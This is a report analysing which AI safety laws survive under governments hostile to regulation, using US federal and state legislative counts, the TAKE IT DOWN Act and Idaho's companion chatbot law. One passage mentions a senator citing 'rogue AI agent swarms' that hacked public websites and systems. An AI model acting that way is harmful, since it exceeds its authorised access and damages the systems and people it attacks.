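# Which AI safety measures survive under governments hostile to regulation

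## The governments in question and what counts as a measure surviving

AI safety measures are laws and government programmes that aim to prevent AI systems from causing harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself or an attack on a power grid. Congress, federal agencies and all fifty states can make them in the United States, while Parliament and national regulators are mostly responsible for them in the United Kingdom. Since January 2025, the US has had a federal government that regards most such rules as an obstacle to a vital industry. Many Republican-led states and successive British governments have also been slow to add any. Some measures still became law, while others failed in committee, were vetoed or lost most of their content.

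One theory of why some bills pass and others fail is that the outcome depends on what their backers call them. A bill passes if it is presented as child protection or national security, and fails if it is presented as AI regulation. The rival theory is that legislators vote on what the bill requires companies to do, whatever it is called. Choosing between these theories requires defining some terms and knowing who opposes which measures.

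### What makes a government deregulatory

In this report, a deregulatory coalition is a governing majority whose declared policy is to remove or avoid rules on AI. The term includes factions within the majority that want exceptions, but not legislatures that have never taken up AI regulation.

The Trump administration is the clearest case of a government hostile to AI regulation. On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI risks, and his administration later cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Three days into the term, he credited the country's lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His position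 has not softened much since. In September 2026, several current and former employees of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks from their own companies' products. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which Boudreaux quoted in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (2026).

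The Trump administration has intervened in the AI industry despite its hostility to regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by June 2026 AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In late September Trump hosted the signing of a 308-word voluntary pact under which advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior safety post at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". The administration seems to oppose standing law that binds companies in advance, but it remains free to intervene case by case and to ask for promises.

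Republican trifectas, states where the party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, vary in how they treat AI regulation. State legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and states under both parties have restricted how chatbots deal with children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has gone further and called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. Yet the White House opposed HB 286, a Republican's transparency bill in Utah.

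The United Kingdom is useful as a mild case because its governments since 2023 have been reluctant rather than hostile, putting off new AI rules without campaigning against the idea of them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper in 2023 that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new statute. Labour took office in July 2024 promising binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but introduced no bill in its first year. Both governments funded a state body to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

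### The case against AI rules

The opponents have a real case, and a drafter who treats it as mere cover for industry will misjudge votes.

The most concrete argument against state AI laws is the cost of complying with fifty different sets of them. Trump made this argument in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. A company that sells software nationwide has to learn and obey every state's rules, which is harder for a start-up than for Google. Trump added that some states in effect regulate business beyond their borders, intruding on interstate commerce. The burden depends on how much the laws differ. So far, state laws for developers of the largest models have tended to be similar. In 2026, for example, Illinois legislators borrowed from laws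 in California and New York and added an audit requirement. The complaint is probably stronger against laws on everyday uses of AI, which affect many small firms and vary more.

Another argument against regulation is competition with China. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) treats as a summary of his whole doctrine. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants guardrails that preserve innovation and the country's "edge over China". On this view a lost lead could be permanent, so even modest delay is dangerous. The argument is stronger against a rule that delays a model's release than against one that requires a company to publish a document. Its factual premise is also disputed. Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold,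 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's own position. Rivalry with China is also a standard argument for some measures, especially chip export controls.

The free speech objection was first raised against laws on bias. Trump's order singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. But he also told the Commerce Secretary to look for state laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Any duty to publish a safety plan compels speech of a kind, so legislators who write transparency bills should expect to face this argument in court.

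Johnson worries mainly about timing. He has warned Congress against rushing into rules it does not yet understand, and told reporters that legislatures have a "reflex" to cover things in red tape. Trump says the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The concern about timing has some merit, because a statute can stay on the books for decades while, as Robinson put it, the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". But Robinson saw this as a reason to pass binding law, because the next model was so close.

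Finally, some critics distrust the AI companies themselves. Venture capitalists close to Trump see the labs' safety warnings as a ploy by dominant firms to lock in rules that suit them. Critics elsewhere noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown shortly before selling shares to the public. This suspicion is hard to dismiss entirely, because a requirement that a large lab can easily afford may keep a smaller rival out. But the objection applies only to how some rules are designed, and many bills address it by exempting small developers.

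Most opponents of AI regulation accept some rules. For example, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, favours "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns".

### The factions and what each will accept

Technology investors and their White House allies oppose AI regulation most firmly. Their best-known voice is David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who says that labs worried about the pace of development should slow themselves down. The head of Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, advises Trump on science and technology. Their ally in the Senate is Ted Cruz of Texas, who stood beside Trump at the signing of the December 2025 order. This group will accept voluntary commitments. It will also accept a single light federal standard, provided that it preempts (displaces) state laws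 on the same subject. The group has conceded some carve-outs, or exceptions, for certain classes of state law. In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

Social conservatives are concerned first with harm to children and families. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Katie Britt of Alabama, both Republican senators, have sponsored a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots, which sustain a personal relationship with the user. Hawley is also working with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a much broader proposal for a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Hawley's "populist push" has exposed a split in the Republican Party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's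 newest obsession* (2026), which relayed reporting by Politico.

Security hawks care about what China can buy and what an enemy could do with an American model. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has pressed for tighter limits on chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly criticised Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for being too soft on chip exports to China (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026). Trump said he understood "both sides". Hawks will accept export controls and government testing for dangerous capabilities. A few will go further under pressure from events. Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and the 2026 Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had persuaded him that "we must slow down development".

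Defenders of state authority, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, object to the federal government stopping states from making their own AI rules, whatever they think of the rules themselves. Blackburn led the 2025 effort that ended with the Senate voting 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. These politicians will accept almost anything their own legislatures pass. Not all of them oppose federal action. Cox, for example, called on Congress to create a national framework.

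The dissenters are still a minority. In Boudreaux's account, most congressional Republicans worry more about regulating too much. More than a dozen of the roughly 270 Republicans in the two chambers told MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), but that doesn't mean they would vote for a duty. Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, is trying to increase that number with a $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives, which it launched in July 2026, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. A better sign for advocates may be that John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks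 and report them.

The White House is also divided on AI. In the same week that Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in its standfirst that senior officials were meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails. Susie Wiles ran White House AI policy for eight months while she was chief of staff, and her departure left what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls a void. A sponsor who wins over one adviser may find someone else in charge of AI policy a month later.

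### Where a bill can die

Most bills in Congress die in committee because the chair never schedules a vote, so nobody has to go on record against them. The chair may have other priorities. In September 2026, while Democrats demanded immediate AI safety legislation, Republicans on the House Science Committee were publicising their investigation into whether foreign influence was behind opposition to data centres.

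A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the Speaker controls in the House. Speaker Johnson indicated in the same month that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess running past Election Day. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Johnson said he would call members back for a vote "if we had the solution". The Speaker's scheduling decision can therefore stop a bill that might have had the votes, without any recorded vote.

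Both chambers must then pass the same text, and most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Sponsors try to get round these obstacles by adding a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year or cannot let lapse. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

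State bills go through a similar process that ends with a governor, and governors outside a deregulatory coalition can also veto them. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in 2024. The Associated Press found that state legislators have since moved from wide-ranging bills to narrower ones, after governors judged the earlier versions too burdensome for the industry.

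Even after a law is signed, a later legislature can repeal it or postpone its start, a court can strike it down, and Congress can preempt it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Measures that rest on an executive order are weaker still, because a new president can end them with a signature. Trump ended Biden's order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

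Sometimes one bill creates a federal measure and overrides state ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that paired a federal AI framework with three years of preemption of state laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Whether passing it would have been a gain for AI safety depends on which state laws it would have displaced and what it would have replaced them with.

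### Survival, frame and obligation

In this report, survival means how far a measure gets and how many of its original duties remain at each stage. The stages are introduction by a legislator, committee approval, passage by the legislature, the executive's signature, taking effect, and enforcement. The last stage is the hardest, and a law that no official has ever enforced has not reached it. A bill that becomes law after losing its audits and penalties has survived less fully than one that kept them.

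A measure's frame is the purpose its backers give for it, such as protecting children or national security. Its obligation is what it legally requires someone to do or stop doing. The frame can change while the obligation stays the same, as with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The senators introduced it in September 2025. A year later they pressed for a vote by citing recent cases of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public websites and systems, which had not happened when they wrote the bill. Their reason for urgency had changed, but the bill still called for federal evaluation of AI systems.

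By obligation, most measures fall into one of six types.

| Type of measure | What it makes someone do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on specific harmful content | People must not make or publish certain material; platforms must take it down | Sexual images of a real person without consent |
| Product duties for chatbots | Operators must build in protections, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine | State laws on companion chatbots and children |
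| Government testing | Developers give officials access to a model, or an agency must evaluate it | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
| Chip export controls | Chipmakers need a licence to sell to certain countries, or may not sell at all | Limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China |
| Frontier developer transparency and audits | Developers publish safety plans, report incidents or hire an outside auditor | Laws in California and New York; the Illinois audit bill |
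| Broad duties on high-risk uses | Businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring or lending must assess and reduce harm | Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination |

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and legislators usually define it by computing power and revenue. The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The types of measure burden different groups. A content ban mainly affects wrongdoers and platforms, and a transparency law mainly affects a few rich companies. A broad duty on high-risk uses affects employers, banks and hospitals in every legislator's district.

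Some proposals fit none of the six. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want AI systems to include a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Both were still proposals in September 2026.

### One Congress

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped seven Senate seats, giving them at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would win about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the totals might reach 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, with votes still being counted. Republicans give up control in January 2027, but Trump remains president, with veto power,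 until January 2029.

Even with those numbers, Democrats would need four to six Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, which is plausible for a bill backed by Hawley or Thune. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 30 to 35 House Republicans. Forecasts therefore depend on what Trump would do. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill tougher than Obernolte and Trahan's within months and thinks Trump might sign it. Basu, writing before the election, could hardly imagine agreement on federal regulation until early 2029, whoever won. Londono expects only light-touch bills to get through because of the veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

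The federal record of AI measures under a deregulatory coalition covers a single Congress, from January 2025 to January 2027, with one president and one Speaker throughout. Bills that have not passed by the end of it lapse. This is a very small sample, and we often can't tell whether a bill failed because of its content or because Speaker Johnson never brought it to the floor. The states provide more cases and more variety, but the set of Republican trifectas is changing too, since Texas and Georgia, two of the largest, have both elected Democratic governors.

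## Counting which measures passed and which failed

State legislators introduced 1,208 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, or 12%, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* estimates that fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law, so the 88% failure rate for AI bills doesn't necessarily reflect hostility to AI rules. To learn whether AI safety bills do worse than others, or whether child protection bills do better, a drafter has to compare passage rates, which requires a list that includes the bills that failed.

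### Building the list

The count depends heavily on which bills are included. MultiState's list is broad enough to include bills on study committees and self-driving cars. Of its 144 laws, only 28 put a duty on private companies that build or use AI. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), 22 bound only public agencies, and 27 contained no duties at all. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, tracked a narrower list of 210 bills that could affect private AI companies, leaving out changes to criminal law and bills that mention AI only in passing. About 9% of those bills had passed.

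Each side of the preemption fight cites the count that supports its case. David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of "fifty states going in fifty different directions". Hayden (2026) responded by counting laws instead in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Of 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025, only 33 regulated developers or businesses using AI, and they came from 12 states. Those 33 laws are the better group for judging whether safety measures survive, because a law that funds a university course meets none of the resistance that a duty on companies does.

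Each bill then gets a row, which records its obligations, how it was framed, the sponsor's party, which party controls the state, the stage the bill reached and the duties still in it at that point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) is a good model for recording obligations. It has a column for each kind of provision, such as regular disclosures, age checks, risk assessments and independent audits, so a reader can see what a bill does without relying on its title.

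The frame is harder to code. The coder should take it from the bill's title and the sponsor's statements at introduction, and should record it before looking up what happened to the bill, because someone who already knows that a bill passed will be tempted to remember it as a child safety bill.

The count also depends on when a bill is treated as enacted. Gluck and colleagues counted a bill once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not yet signed. Their 20 enacted bills included California's AB 1064, on children and companion chatbots, and SB 11, on AI imitations of real people. Governor Newsom vetoed both (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026), so a tenth of the bills the study counted as enacted were vetoed.

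Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of AI bills in 2025, while Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that passed. A Republican's bill was therefore about twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's. But Republicans' bills often dealt with liability protections and government use of AI, so the gap may come from what the bills required rather than who wrote them. Republicans' share of the successful bills was also much higher earlier in the year, closer to 75%, before California passed its large batch.

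### Which subjects passed most often in 2025

The most useful public data on this subject comes from *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a student team's paper from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center. It sorts bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures' database into themes and, for the five most common, lists the states that passed the most bills. Adding up those lists gives a minimum number of laws for each theme, and so a minimum passage rate.

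| Theme | Bills introduced | Laws passed (at least) | Rate (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 | 18 | 28% |
| Child safety | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| Government's own use of AI | 223 | 25 | 11% |
| Consumer protection | 113 | 10 | 9% |

The figure for government use could be much too low, because that list leaves out states with fewer than four laws. The data are also preliminary. Even so, child safety bills passed at more than twice the minimum rate for consumer protection bills, which seems to support the theory that a bill's framing decides whether it passes.

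I don't think the table can bear that weight.

The themes mix purposes with requirements. "Child safety" is a purpose and "transparency and labelling" is a requirement, so a bill that makes chatbots identify themselves to children could go under either. Many of the bills that passed were also easy to support. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), which reports the count for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that states regulated where harms were easy to see and enforcement looked feasible. The Texas laws on children and deepfakes, for example, relied more on criminal penalties for specific harms than on procedures for companies. This explanation, based on what the bills covered, also fits the counts.

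Jamison and Palacios Figueroa also found that, across the five themes, Texas considered 41 bills and enacted more than a quarter, while New York considered 76 and enacted few. Part of that difference may come from double counting. According to MultiState, legislators in New York and several other states often introduce the same measure in both chambers under two numbers, so two bills can produce only one law. If the count included both, it understates New York's enactment rate.

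### Republican and Democratic states in 2026

The best count for 2026 comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), whose director published half-year figures in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). By 1 July, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. By the end of 2025, the totals were 46 states and 159 laws. The center publishes its full-year report each December, so the July figures are the latest for now.

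Brennen thinks federal efforts to preempt state laws may have reduced the number of states acting. Legislative calendars explain some of the drop. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. All four passed AI laws in 2025, according to the Florida count, so the calendar could explain as many as four of the ten missing states. Another ten states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July.

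Party made little difference to whether a state passed an AI law. Brennen reports that about 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had enacted at least one. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists 23 Republican and 16 Democratic trifectas in 2026, so those percentages correspond to 14 and 11 states. Three of the Republican trifectas (Texas, Montana and North Dakota) had no regular session that year. Without them, the Republican rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, about the same as the Democratic rate.

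That leaves four of the 11 divided states with a new AI law. Divided government may be a bigger obstacle than Republican government, but this is a guess, because there are only 11 divided states and some may still be in session.

Brennen also checked whether Trump's threat to withhold money, in practice federal broadband funds, had deterred states from passing AI laws. States that had enacted AI laws by July had an average of $742.2 million in such funding, against $920.9 million for those that had not. States with more to lose may have held back, but the gap depends on California. Brennen calculated that a single AI law there would reverse the comparison, to $873.7 million for states with AI laws and $779.6 million for those without, and California has since enacted several.

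The two parties rarely write these laws together. Only 31% of the 2026 laws had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as the 32% in 2025, and 7% had primary sponsors from both parties, down from 11%. But Republican and Democratic legislatures increasingly passed laws on the same subjects separately, which a count of bipartisan bills would not show.

More state measures became law after July. In September Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, and in October Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

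The most recent survey is from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology firms. Jones (2026) announced it on 1 December in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The association found that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation. It warned of fragmented rules and called for "a consistent national approach". Its members would benefit from one, so the claim of fragmentation is worth checking against other sources. For instance, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, judged the new chatbot laws "more alike than they are different". The CCIA also listed California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on AI guardrails. All four are Democratic trifectas, so the list obscures how many Republican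 trifectas had passed chatbot laws.

### A worked example: chatbot and frontier laws

Companion chatbots drew more legislation than any other AI subject in 2026. By July, Brennen had counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. In 2025, only California and New York, both Democratic, passed such laws. The exemption for child safety in Trump's order may have helped, though Brennen thinks the subject would have drawn attention anyway.

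The share of states that passed a chatbot law is more informative than the share of bills that became law, because a legislature with four competing chatbot bills needs to pass only one of them. Eight of 23 Republican trifectas (35%) passed a chatbot law, as did six of 16 Democratic ones (38%), so one more Republican state would have put the Republicans ahead. The Future of Privacy Forum has since counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, so the 14 laws are only 11% of the bills, close to the rate for AI bills in general.

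The result also depends on what counts as a chatbot law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states, including California and New York, whose laws date from 2025. Of the other ten states, only four are Republican trifectas (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) and six are Democratic ones. Brennen's count includes "companion-chatbot or similar laws", which probably explains the difference. For example, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) includes Tennessee's ban on AI systems posing as licensed mental health professionals, but Tobey and colleagues leave it out. The parties are level under the broader definition, but Democratic trifectas were about twice as likely to act under the narrower one.

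Frontier AI laws are rarer. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. Connecticut, also under full Democratic control, enacted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

| Laws counted | Republican trifectas (of 23) | Democratic trifectas (of 16) |
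|---|---|---|
| Chatbot laws, first half of 2026, Brennen's count | 8 (35%) | 6 (38%) |
| Chatbot laws of 2026 on the list by Tobey and colleagues | 4 (17%) | 6 (38%) |
| Frontier laws, 2025 and 2026 | 0 (0%) | 3 (19%) |

Democratic trifectas have passed three frontier laws and Republican trifectas none, but three laws is a small sample. If the laws had been distributed at random among the 39 trifectas, all three would have landed in Democratic states about 6% of the time. The pattern is probably real, given that the White House opposed even a Republican's transparency bill in Utah, but a single law in a Republican state would break it.

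Broad duties to prevent discrimination by AI have the worst record. Brennen and colleagues found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills introduced in 2025 failed. Of the 210 bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, about two dozen covered high-risk uses, and 19 of those never got past introduction. In 2026 Colorado cut back its law, the broadest in the country, and Brennen described a "near total collapse" of such protections.

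Such bills also stalled in California and New York while those states were passing frontier laws, so Republican control cannot explain the failures. The bills' content seems to matter, since their duties would have reached far more businesses than the frontier laws. Their stated purpose may also have hurt them. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the retreat to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes, which made it awkward to justify a bill as a way to prevent discrimination.

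### How the counts mislead

A tally gives every law the same weight, so Mississippi's law setting up an AI task force counts as much as California's frontier AI law. Texas's HB 149 counts just as much, although legislators removed many of its duties on private companies before passing it. A state can therefore rank higher by passing weak laws, and a bill that loses its main duties before it passes still counts as a success. Recording the duties left at each stage corrects for this, but it requires reading every version of the bill.

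Definitions affect the totals as well as the subtotals. For 2025, NYU counted 159 AI laws, MultiState 144, and Jamison and Palacios Figueroa roughly 100. The gap is wider for deepfakes. MultiState found 67 laws, while the Florida lists add up to 18, perhaps because the students filed some deepfake laws under other themes. Rates from different trackers are comparable only if the trackers used the same definitions.

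Counts of passed and failed bills can mislead if they ignore legislative calendars. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so a bill that had not passed by December 2025 may still have been pending. The end of 2026 is a better point to count it as failed. Texas's count for 2026 is zero because its legislature did not meet. A comparison of the parties is more reliable if it covers a full two-year cycle or leaves out the states that did not meet.

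Bill trackers include only bills that someone filed. Legislators who expect a hostile committee chair or a veto often don't file a bill, or may file a milder one. This could make a state with cautious legislators look friendly to AI safety. Texas's high success rate may mean only that its legislators introduced what they already knew would pass. The same problem affects comparisons of how bills are framed. If sponsors present a bill as child protection mainly when they expect it to pass, child protection bills will have a high success rate even if the framing never changed a vote.

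## Measures presented as child protection

The clearest success among bills presented as child protection is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Republican-led states have since passed laws on companion chatbots that also aim to protect children. But bills with the same aim failed in Florida, Tennessee and Congress, so this framing alone can't explain which bills passed.

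### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Take It Down Act began with an incident at a school in October 2023, when students used "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, on pictures of two classmates. The victims' families later asked Congress for a federal law (Miers, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, 2025). Ted Cruz first introduced the bill in 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026), and members of both parties quickly signed on. Melania Trump then championed it. The Senate passed it in February 2025, and the House followed on 28 April by 409 votes to 2.

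Cruz wrote the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) even though he belongs to the faction most opposed to AI regulation. He was probably willing to because the law puts duties on people who publish intimate images and on platforms that host them, but none on companies that train AI models.

The crime covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from the real thing. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. If the victim is a child, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making a forgery and keeping it private is not.

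The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, but not to email or internet providers. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The Act leaves similar state laws in place, as the National Law Review notes, so it gave defenders of state authority no reason to object.

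Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives make her fear plausible. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith can't be held liable, while one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a large fine. The Act also sets no penalty for a false request. A company with thousands of requests and two days to judge each one will be tempted to remove everything, including news photos and legal pornography. The removal duty is still too new to show how often this happens.

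In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act is less vulnerable to this argument because it punishes publication rather than possession and covers only images of identifiable people. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Act's 48-hour removal duty is constitutional.

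Prosecutors could use the Act's criminal provisions as soon as Trump signed it. The first person convicted under them was James Strahler of Ohio, who received 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so most of that sentence probably reflects conduct that was already illegal. But Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, and the Act let prosecutors charge him with publishing them.

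Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC (2026) began enforcement on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. A day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. These letters accused the companies of having no process for removal requests, not of offering the tools, which the Act doesn't ban.

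In its September notice *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit. By then, the agency had announced enforcement letters but no lawsuits. The Act has therefore reached the last stage of survival for individuals who publish images but is only beginning to reach it for platforms.

Some states have tried to regulate the companies that offer image generators, which the federal Act does not do. In February 2026, Utah's House voted unanimously for a bill requiring large platforms to get a person's consent before their tools generate an intimate image of that person, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

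### Chatbot laws in four Republican-led states

Companion chatbot laws put duties on AI companies. Idaho's S 1297, the Conversational AI Safety Act, is a useful example because its full history is public. Its sponsor, Senator Toews, presented it to the Idaho Senate State Affairs Committee in February 2026 as a way to protect minors. The committee's *Minutes* (2026) list one witness, a Google representative, who spoke in favour. The committee approved the bill by voice vote in an 18-minute meeting that also dealt with three other proposals.

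The final text, Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026), gives chatbot operators three duties towards all users. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service. They may not knowingly program the chatbot to claim that it provides professional mental health care.

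Operators have extra duties toward users they know are under 18. They must tell these users that they are talking to AI, either with a permanent notice or with a reminder at the start of each session and every three hours after that. They may not give points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep a child chatting. They must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images, claiming to be human or sentient, simulating emotional dependence or playing out a romance between an adult and a minor. Operators must give parents of children under 13 tools to manage the child's privacy and account settings, and must give parents of teenagers related tools where the risks justify them.

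Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, and families cannot sue under it. The penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, unless the actual damages are higher. For a company the size of Google, the threat of a court order or bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) narrowed the bill on the Senate floor by exempting video game chatbots that are limited to the game, and chatbots used only for customer service, productivity or internal research. But it also widened the bill. The original text defined an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a chatbot, which might have excluded a company that runs its service on another firm's model. Senators deleted "develops and", and extended the privacy and account tools from minors to all account holders.

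Child protection did not unite Idaho's Republicans behind Senate Bill 1297, even though Google supported the bill. According to Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026), the Senate passed the amended version by 21 votes to 12 and the House by 54 to 12. Almost all the no votes came from Republicans. The governor signed the bill on 31 March, and it takes effect in July 2027. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group that scores bills, had rated it negatively. Miller (2026), in *Senate Bill 1297*, objected on the foundation's behalf that it would expand government power over the market and create new penalties.

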